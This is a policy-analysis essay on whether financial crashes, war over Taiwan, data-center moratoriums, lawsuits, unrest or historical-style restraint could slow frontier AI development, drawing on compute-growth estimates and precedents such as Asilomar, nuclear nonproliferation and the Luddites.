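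Even a deep cut in purchases would not stop the stock of chips from growing. When purchases of computing power grow 2.4-fold a year, the latest year's purchases make up about 58 percent of all installed computing power. If companies then halved their spending, and each dollar bought 1.4 times as much as before, they would add 41 percent to the stock in the next year. An 80 percent cut would still add 16 percent, less whatever wore out.

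The length of the delay depends on how long the slump lasts. Two years at 20 to 39 percent of the normal pace would set progress back by 1.2 to 1.6 years, which is close to Todd's guess. This calculation has the same weaknesses as the rule it uses, which probably exaggerates the effect now that AI does some of the research.

Growth in compute might slow even without a crash. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would enlarge AI projects in steps, waiting for returns before each one, and that the waits would get longer. A developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, a major upgrade of a chip factory about two, and a new leading-edge factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster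 around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

Investors have so far been less patient than this argument assumes. OpenAI's spending has grown faster than 2.2-fold since, and companies have committed trillions to the next step before seeing the returns on the last. Long lead times would still matter in a crash, because they delay its effects, as Todd says, and then prolong them. If companies cancelled chip factories and power plants in 2027, the shortage would appear around 2030, possibly after investors had regained their confidence.

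### Did earlier crashes and wars interrupt computing?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has long argued that financial crashes and wars make no difference. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, from the punch-card machines of the 1890s onward, and found that growth had continued smoothly through the Great Depression and both world wars.

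The economist William Nordhaus assembled a more careful series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He confirmed the huge total gain, between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold since people calculated by hand, but found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster progress afterwards. Progress was therefore not smooth, but the war did not slow it. Wartime governments paid for some of the first electronic computers, including Colossus in Britain, built to break codes, and ENIAC in the United States, built to calculate the paths of shells. The Depression is weak evidence for Kurzweil because computing then relied on mechanical calculators and punch cards, and there was no rapid growth to interrupt.

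Kurzweil's curve also measures the wrong thing for this purpose, because it tracks how much computing a dollar buys, not how many dollars people spend. In the calculation above, his trend is the factor of 1.4, which would probably continue through a crash. The rest of the growth comes from rising spending, which a crash might stop.

AI funding has collapsed twice. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI at most universities, and the American defense research agency, DARPA, also made cuts soon afterwards. The second collapse began in 1987, when ordinary desktop computers became good enough to replace the expensive specialised machines that AI companies sold. DARPA cut its AI funding again, many companies failed, and researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for years.

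AI research went on with little money. The LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, dates from 1997. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that the compute used to train AI systems doubled about every 20 months from the 1950s to 2010, or grew roughly 1.5-fold a year. AI researchers benefited from better chips that the rest of the computer industry was paying for. A long crash would slow the growth in training compute to something like that rate.

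AI spending now funds more of AI's supply chain than it did during the earlier collapses. If it collapsed, so would investment in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which go almost entirely into AI chips. But sales of phones and computers would continue to fund progress in advanced logic. The earlier collapses also differed in that AI had disappointed its sponsors and had few paying customers to fall back on.

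The dot-com crash is closer to a crash that AI might have now. The Nasdaq fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and many of the telephone companies that had laid fibre-optic cable across the world went bankrupt. Croucher notes that demand eventually caught up and the networks were used. But glass fibre lasts for decades, whereas a chip is worth far less after five years. If an AI slump took as long to reach bottom, the chips that companies bought just before it would have lost much of their value by then.

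### What losing Taiwan's chip plants would do

A Chinese attack on Taiwan, or a blockade, would directly disrupt the supply of chips, because TSMC does most of its advanced fabrication on the island. Chips already in production would keep arriving for about four months if ships could leave port, and then new supply might drop by around 90%. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its yearly output, so a financial crash would probably come with it.

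If purchases continued at a tenth of the latest year's level, they would add about 6 percent a year to the stock of AI computing power, but wear would offset roughly that much, so the total would hardly grow. Meta recorded about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days of training Llama 3 on some 16,000 H100s, equivalent to 9 percent of the chips in a year. Many of those faults would not have destroyed the chip, so 9 percent is probably a high estimate for young hardware. Even at that rate, 62 percent of today's chips would still be working after five years.

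Time horizons would then grow only slowly, as in any freeze on compute. The leading developers would be partly protected at first, because they could outbid other users for existing chips.

Some advanced chips were being made outside Taiwan by 2026. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024 and was making Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year later, but those wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC planned to open a second Arizona plant in 2027, and Amkor planned to start packaging chips nearby in 2028. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced logic chips outside Taiwan.

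The plants outside Taiwan make perhaps a tenth of the world's advanced logic, but AI chips needed only about 12 percent of the world total in 2025. If governments and buyers diverted nearly all of the surviving capacity from phones and computers to AI, it could in principle supply almost as many AI chips as the world made that year. Engineers would first have to redesign the chips for another company's process, which takes a year or more, and somebody would have to build packaging lines. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, which suggests that this can be done fairly quickly, but TSMC already had its own engineers and suppliers in place. A reasonable guess is two to three years of severe shortage, followed by a partial recovery. Full replacement would take longer than the four to five years that Epoch AI allows for a single leading-edge factory, because many companies would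 be competing for the same machines.

### The Iran war, and what states spend in wartime

The 2026 war with Iran was a milder test of the supply chain. The Persian Gulf exports oil and natural gas, and Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, including a lot of gas from Qatar. In November the Bank of England described the conflict as a "protracted negative supply shock" that had raised energy prices and contributed to higher interest rates. According to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), governments had limited the damage by releasing petroleum from their reserves.

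AI kept growing through all of this. In April, TechInsights' short note *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that up to half of the American data centers planned for 2026 might be delayed or cancelled, and asked whether the boom would "hit a wall". Cloud companies were then investing nearly $700 billion a year. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, so any shortage of helium or energy was too small to stop chip sales from growing.

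The war probably affected AI mainly through interest rates, and that effect was small for the largest companies. An extra percentage point of interest on $305 billion of bonds costs them about $3 billion a year, less than half a percent of their capital spending. The neoclouds are less able to absorb higher rates because they borrow a larger share of what they spend.

War can also increase spending on AI, as it did on computers in the 1940s. Armies want AI for intelligence, cyberattacks and drones. A government that fears losing to a rival with better AI has a reason to fund it when private investors will not. In its lead-time analysis, Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to build faster than usual.

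The original Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American output in its most expensive year, however, and AI construction is on course for nine times that share. The Bank of England warns that high government debts have already reduced states' capacity to respond to shocks. In peacetime a state could probably rescue one or two developers and their data centers, but not sustain the whole industry's growth. A country fighting for its survival can spend much more. The United States spent over a third of its output on the military in 1944. But if a war over Taiwan stopped TSMC from making chips, governments could not quickly replace it, however much they were willing to spend.

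A war could halt frontier development if it disabled the data centers. They are large, easy to find and dependent on outside power. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that one gigawatt of capacity costs about $41 billion to build. An enemy would have to destroy or disconnect the large sites in several countries, since any that survived could continue training. That implies a direct war between major powers, in which AI would be a small part of the losses.

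## Can protest, local bans and lawsuits stop it?

A crash or a war would leave AI developers short of money or chips, while voters can deny them land and permits. Every data center needs approval from a local or state authority, and residents with no influence over OpenAI or Nvidia can vote out the officials who grant it. Americans began to use this power on a large scale in 2026, and their opposition is the best available test of whether the public can slow AI.

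### How the revolt against data centers grew

Towns and counties usually block data centers with a moratorium, a temporary legal ban that gives them time to write rules. Local governments passed 173 of these moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025, according to a count published by Axios (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). By October, nearly 500 communities had a moratorium or a ban (ABC 10 News, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*).

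In July New York's governor paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Maine's legislature had already passed a statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt one popular project.

Texas matters far more, because it is the largest American market. In August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the electricity grid. On September 21 the state also froze permits from its environmental regulator, the TCEQ. This closed off a common way around the grid, building a power plant on site. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) calls a long TCEQ freeze the biggest risk to its forecast of American construction.

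Voters were even more hostile to data centers than officials were. By the day after the November 2026 midterms, they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers that year, and 46 went against the industry, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. They approved 33 of 34 proposed restrictions and rejected all 13 measures that favoured development. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, calculated that the rejected measures won an average of 20 percent of the vote.

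### Why the counts differ

Published totals for August 2026 range from "more than 100" local governments, in McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), to over 500, in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*. A dashboard run by the investment blog Interconnected showed 183.

The counts differ partly because trackers include different things. Some count only moratoriums now in force, while others add permanent bans and expired pauses. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) found 222 moratoriums in April, but that total also includes those on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. Trackers can also differ in whether they count a renewed moratorium once or twice.

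Trackers also search differently. Bommarito, whose data Axios used for its monthly figures, collected about 4,400 documents using AI research agents. A laboratory affiliated with the University of Virginia counts moratoriums it has reviewed, and has only 73 for June. Its monthly count fell to 57 in August and 28 in September, according to Hunter, so the monthly number may have peaked. All the trackers show a steep rise in 2026.

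### Why most bans delay nothing

The number of moratoriums is a poor guide to how much computing power they block. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction through permit filings and satellite images, audited each affected project. It found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in moratorium areas in October, but expected only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, to be delayed. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares this with the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. The audit did not include the Texas freeze.

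Many bans have little effect because nobody was planning to build there. Boise, Idaho, imposed one in November when it had no pending applications for very large data centers. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers until 2031 although nobody had proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Maine's vetoed ban would have covered less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, concluded that it could not lawfully adopt a moratorium because Virginia's courts do not allow them. It instead made new data centers apply for special approval.

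Other bans apply where a project is planned but only stop the county from granting new zoning approvals, so they don't affect a developer that already has one. Bommarito found that 77 percent of the moratorium texts contained no exemptions, but he advises local officials to exempt approved projects, since a landowner who loses existing rights may be entitled to compensation.

The most common moratorium lasts a year, while a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land to completion. A project that doesn't need its next local permit for 18 months can wait for such a moratorium to expire. Some pauses are much shorter. The city council in Memphis, Tennessee, split 6–6 over an 18-month moratorium and then passed one of 135 days. However, governments can extend moratoria, and Hunter reports that at least 25 have done so.

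### The much larger figures for blocked projects

Figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, seem to contradict the audit. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed that quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the next quarter as 45 projects worth $68 billion.

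These figures cover all kinds of disruption, including projects that failed in a zoning hearing or met organised opposition without any moratorium, and they value each project at its announced price. SemiAnalysis estimates only how much capacity in moratorium areas will open later than it would have otherwise. Its estimate therefore excludes a $10 billion plan with no customer, electricity or equipment, which the broader figures count in full.

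Announced plans are a poor guide to construction. By April, developers had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large projects to the Texas grid, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, classify 311 gigawatts as phantom demand. They also criticize the research firm Sightline Climate for relying on announced plans in the estimate behind Bloomberg's report that half of 2026's data centers might be delayed. Sightline counted about 5 gigawatts under construction for that year, but SemiAnalysis found more than that at the two largest cloud companies alone.

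SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and the industry, and outsiders can't check most of its data. Its record is good so far, since its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by less than 5 percent in six months, but its forecast for later years is less certain. *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028* (Morales, 2026) reports a projection in which capacity nearly doubles despite the bans, but would almost triple if sites at risk of delay were included. In that projection, the sites at risk would add nearly as much capacity as the country has now, though bans are only one of the risks.

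### Where blocked projects go

Large developers buy land in several places and expect that they won't be able to build on all of it. When a council looks likely to reject a project, they often withdraw it before the vote so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public rejection. They then move to a friendlier county, submit a different design, or choose an old industrial site that needs fewer approvals. xAI, for example, built its first large AI data center inside an existing warehouse.

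When a data center is blocked, its equipment also goes elsewhere. Some manufacturers of transformers and other electrical equipment have sold out three or four years ahead, so a cancelled order goes to the next buyer in line. The chips go to other data centers. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect that memory and logic chips may become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If so, blocking some buildings would hardly reduce the world's computing power, because there would be too few chips to fill all the planned data centers.

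Opponents have delayed Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico that Oracle planned for OpenAI's use, without a moratorium. The campus was to generate its own electricity from gas. Regulators found that its turbines could exceed pollution limits, and received about 7,155 public comments. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed gas from a single new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal officials opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029 instead of 2027. Opponents were able to slow each step because the plan needed several approvals and had no alternative route for its fuel.

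Such delays also cost money. Lenders may charge Oracle even higher interest if they fear its data centers will open two years late. Local opposition could therefore do more damage by frightening lenders than by blocking sites.

### What a statewide freeze could do

States control the air, water and grid permits that local bans usually don't cover. Barkin and colleagues expected 62.2 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2028, most of which had not started construction by November 2026. Texas accounts for nearly 30 percent of that capacity. If Texas resumed permitting soon after the grid operator's report, due on December 10, many projects could withstand the freeze. If it waited for new laws to take effect, the freeze would last close to a year.

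The cloud companies' computing power grows 2.4-fold a year, so each year's additions make up 58 percent of the total at the end of that year. Losing 6 percent of those additions would leave the total 3.5 percent lower, equivalent to roughly two weeks of growth.

| Capacity that opens a year late | Share of that year's American additions | Delay in the growth of compute |
|---|---|---|
| The three projects in the October audit | 6% of 2027 | 2 weeks |
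| Everything due in Texas | 30% of 2028 | 2.6 months |
| Everything due in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause | 48% of 2028 | 4.5 months |

The last two rows are near-worst cases for a one-year freeze, in which every project in the state still needs a permit and nobody installs the chips elsewhere. A multi-year freeze across most states would be far more serious, though developers could then build abroad.

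A national moratorium would prevent developers from avoiding state and local bans by building elsewhere in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one for AI data centers above 20 megawatts, to last until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. Brookings found in July that the proposal had gained little support in Congress, partly because members feared losing ground to China. President Trump strongly supports construction, and on December 3 he signed a law to speed up federal permits. Data centers rarely need those permits, so states keep most of their power over construction.

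### Do people want to slow AI, or only to keep it out of town?

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Their main reason was the use of water, energy and other resources, followed by concerns such as quality of life, electricity bills and noise. Developers can address many of these complaints without building less. They can pay for grid upgrades, change the cooling system or offer households credits on their bills, as Barkin and colleagues point out. Of the 20 candidates for governor they examined, 11 wanted conditions of this kind and nine wanted a pause.

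Polls about AI itself also find large majorities for caution. In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72 percent of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But these majorities had existed for years without producing a federal law that slowed AI. People can agree with a pollster without acting on that view, and most voters choose candidates for other reasons. Data Center Watch found limited evidence that even a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

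Local opposition has been more effective because a few dozen residents can influence a county board. Aton (2026) notes in *Coming to a county near you* that companies now have to lobby hundreds of local governments, each with its own rules. Opponents of nuclear power also started with local fights over individual plants. Local opposition to data centers is only about two years old. It would slow AI much more if anger about water and noise turned into support for national limits on AI.

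### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

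A win in court would affect AI more than all the local bans together, but the plaintiffs have a lot to prove. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under its unfair competition law to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and fear of a future catastrophe doesn't meet that requirement. The nonprofits may still be able to sue, because the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert staff and resources to counter the practice.

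They must then persuade a judge that building frontier models is unlawful or unfair. Under one test, the judge weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Under another, the practice must be linked to a policy already in legislation. The leaders' warnings are useful evidence of harm, but the companies can point to their many customers, and no American law forbids training a powerful model. California courts can also refuse to decide a case under this law if it would require them to set complex economic policy, which they regard as the job of legislators and regulators.

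Finally, the plaintiffs need to show that an order would prevent the harm, but it would bind only five companies, and Chinese developers could continue. The companies would also appeal the order, probably for years. Litigation is therefore very unlikely to halt development completely. But if the case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about risk, which might persuade legislators to act.

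### What machine-breaking achieved

The best-known violent resistance to technology began in England in 1811, when textile workers who called themselves followers of "Ned Ludd" smashed machines they blamed for low wages and unemployment. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

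In Yorkshire, the Luddites attacked machines for finishing woollen cloth but failed to stop their spread. According to figures quoted in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the county's gig mills, which raised the surface of the cloth, increased from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, and its mechanical shears from about 100 to 1,462. By 1817, more than a third of the 3,378 skilled shearmen were out of work. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in *The Machine Breakers* (1952) that many machine-breakers wanted better pay more than an end to machinery, and that "collective bargaining by riot" sometimes won them higher wages.

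The Swing riots of 1830 did more to limit the use of a machine. Farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed nearly 400 threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work of separating grain from straw. The courts executed 19 people and sent about 500 to Australia. But Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the riots were the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years.

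Farmers gave up threshing machines more easily than mill owners gave up cloth-finishing machines, because the farmers gained little from them. Labour was cheap, and farmers paid taxes to support the labourers whom the machines put out of work. Some farmers dismantled their machines before the rioters arrived. Mill owners gained much more from their machines and had competitors who used the same kind. AI developers are in the mill owners' position, with far larger profits at stake.

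It also mattered whether the state protected manufacturers. Jeff Horn, in *The Path Not Taken* (2006), argues that French workers who broke machines during the Revolution discouraged manufacturers from mechanising for decades, because the French authorities could not suppress them as the British authorities suppressed machine-breakers. Modern governments are much stronger, and AI may help them watch protesters.

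Unrest could still grow if AI put many people out of work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Rage Against the Machines* (2020) that the Swing riots were more common where threshing machines had spread, and that this effect was weaker where labourers could find work in nearby industry. The reaction to AI may similarly depend on how easily people who lose their jobs can find new ones.

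### Could social collapse end technological development?

Some people argue that only a breakdown of society could stop technology. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, made the most extreme version of this argument. He killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. Newspapers published his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future* in 1995 after he threatened to kill again.

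Kaczynski claimed that reform always fails, because each new technology is attractive by itself and society then reorganises until people can't do without it. He thought acute social stress could make the whole system break down. Simple tools would survive, but advanced technology would disappear along with the large organisations it depends on. If the breakdown lasted a generation, he expected rebuilding to take centuries.

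His murders had no visible effect on technology. Between his first bomb and his last, the number of transistors in an Intel processor rose from 29,000 to 5.5 million. The claim about organisations is more plausible, and it fits AI unusually well. A small workshop could not make an EUV machine. Without replacements and steady electricity, today's chips would gradually stop working.

The main objection is that development resumes wherever order holds. When the western Roman Empire collapsed, many of its aqueducts decayed, but Constantinople maintained its own for centuries. During the extreme disorder of the Cultural Revolution, China's universities stopped admitting students normally, but the country still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970 because the government protected the programmes it considered vital to its survival. A government that saw AI the same way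 would probably protect its data centers before almost anything else.

Kaczynski himself wrote that the revolution would have to be worldwide, since otherwise the remaining industrial countries would move ahead. Collapse in a few places, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could delay frontier AI by years, as a war over Taiwan would. Survivors elsewhere would still have the published research and many copies of open-weight models, and they would know that advanced chips can be made, so they would not need centuries to rebuild. A collapse broad enough to prevent rebuilding would also destroy the industrial farming, medicine and transport that keep billions of people alive.

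## Have societies held back powerful technologies before?

Scientists and governments have sometimes deliberately stopped or slowed a single technology while other research continued, whereas a collapse would stop technologies indiscriminately. These past restrictions are the best historical evidence on whether anyone could do the same with AI.

### Will people build whatever they can?

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated a careful version of this claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He reasons that even a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and scientific understanding improve, so eventually a tiny project can succeed,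 or people can reach the same capability by another route. AI already fits this pattern to some extent, since better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given capability.

Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false, because some capability might always be too difficult, or people might never develop a technology that was within their reach. But he sets no deadline, so a ban that delayed a technology by two centuries would be consistent with the conjecture. We therefore can't use it to judge whether governments could delay AI by ten years.

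We can use history to test the stronger claim that profit and rivalry lead someone to build any valuable technology about as soon as it becomes possible. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a blog post titled "The future of AI is already written". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects such determinism and thinks people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

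### A seven-month pause in genetics

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying tumour genes might infect laboratory workers. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

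Many scientists objected to the recombinant DNA moratorium, but Berg recalled in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone complied. It lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the following year. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks and protective clothing. For some others, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* concludes that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly.

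The NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. Most of the scientists worked at universities and had little to sell, though that was already changing. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, a biochemist who helped invent the method, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Even without strong commercial interests, the agreement didn't end the dispute. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH when it issued the rules, describes about five more years of hearings, proposed laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Berg doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could settle newer controversies, because economic self-interest and ethical conflict often make compromise impossible.

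### Cloned and gene-edited children

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning people, and nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Technical difficulty isn't the only obstacle, since companies sell cloned dogs and horses, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But people lose very little by giving up human cloning. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so the first attempts on humans would probably have caused many failed pregnancies, and infertile couples already had safer treatments.

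Editing an embryo's genes could be worth more, because the child and its descendants would inherit the change. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries, of which 25 banned the practice by law. Four others, including China, had only guidelines, which are harder to enforce. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have edited the embryos of twin girls. Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, explains that He wanted to make the girls resistant to HIV and used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. A third child followed in 2019. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His violation also led China to make implanting edited embryos a crime. Apparently no other scientist has followed his example.

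This restraint may not last. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium, which has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September 2026 a New York startup, Origin Genomics, was trying to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Researchers have also made progress with base editing, a newer technique that is often better than earlier CRISPR methods (Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). Doctors had already used it to treat a baby with a dangerous genetic disorder. This case fits Bostrom's reasoning well, because scientists developing permitted treatments also made the forbidden use easier.

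### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors. The United States had ended its programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already gave it a stronger deterrent. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that also did civilian research.

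In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The secret lasted so long partly because a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

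Attempts to restrain nuclear weapons began before any existed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and a few others asked colleagues not to publish research on nuclear fission, so that Germany couldn't use it. A team in Paris published anyway. American journals began to withhold such papers in 1940, and two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had disappeared. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to build one too.

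Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than people had expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce these are expensive and hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries let international inspectors check their nuclear material. Many also relied on a promise of protection from the United States or the Soviet Union instead of building their own bomb. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

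The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained countries without nuclear weapons far more than those that already had them. The world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968, when the treaty was signed, to about 70,000 in 1986. A similar arrangement for AI could keep new developers out while leaving the leading ones free to continue, in which case frontier progress would hardly slow.

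### Nuclear power, supersonic airliners and Japanese guns

Limits on the use of a technology can also slow its improvement. New technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them, and nuclear power plants did so until about 1970. Public opposition and safety rules then reduced construction, so engineers learned less and costs rose. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) estimates that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Italy and Germany closed all their reactors, but France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Worldwide, nuclear power's share of electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent. Countries that built fewer reactors could burn coal or gas instead.

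Korzekwa was very uncertain whether limiting the use of AI would similarly slow the development of dangerous systems, since developers can improve these systems with little outside use. Anthropic and OpenAI kept strong models unreleased in 2026, which supports this doubt, although companies still need sales to pay for chips.

Supersonic airliners failed mainly because they were unprofitable. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, after complaints about its cost, noise and possible damage to the ozone layer, and in 1973 American regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, but it burned so much fuel that only their own national airlines bought it. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and has had no successor. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban. Ordinary jets were so much cheaper to run that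 airlines might have bought few supersonic ones even without the ban.

Japan is a more doubtful example. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese made and used firearms on a large scale in the sixteenth century and then returned to the sword for more than 200 years. Other historians dispute this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes guns as common farm tools, which villagers used against animals that damaged their crops. The government and regional lords also kept guns for their soldiers. Japan was at peace and had almost closed its borders, so it had little reason to develop better weapons, unlike states that fear one another today. Its rulers began to rearm soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

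### What researchers conclude from such cases

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have also avoided creating gene-edited children, even though they have no formal agreement and she thinks the technology could make a country more competitive. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to dismiss temporary delays, which could still be worth having.

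Korzekwa works at AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded. He draws his lessons from three detailed case studies of nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would artificially cool the planet. Geoengineering might provide $1–10 trillion a year in benefits at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet scientists and activists have largely prevented even small experiments. But this taboo was not very stable. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years.

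Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone could have collected these benefits. A company that cooled the planet would struggle to charge everyone who benefited, so the real incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. When he wrote, annual funding for AI was around $100 billion. Capital spending on AI is now nearly ten times that, and the companies expect to collect much of the return themselves.

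The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that such restraint is more common than it seems, because arms races are famous while technologies that nobody built leave few traces. For example, few people have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. When people learn of an abandoned project, they may assume it could never have worked. Maas concludes that the record justifies slightly more optimism about restraint but doesn't think restraining AI would be easy.

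The way cases are selected can also make restraint look more common than it is. Maas searched for cases of restraint, so his list can't show what share of valuable technologies people held back. Some of his cases may be ordinary commercial failures. He attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Observers can also mistake a secret programme for restraint. In 1985 many would have counted the ban on biological weapons as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

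### Does AI meet the conditions that favoured restraint?

Five conditions seem to have made restraint easier. The table gives a rough judgment of each case, and of frontier AI in 2026.

| Technology | Few producers | Visible facilities | Weak profits | Shared fear | Usable substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
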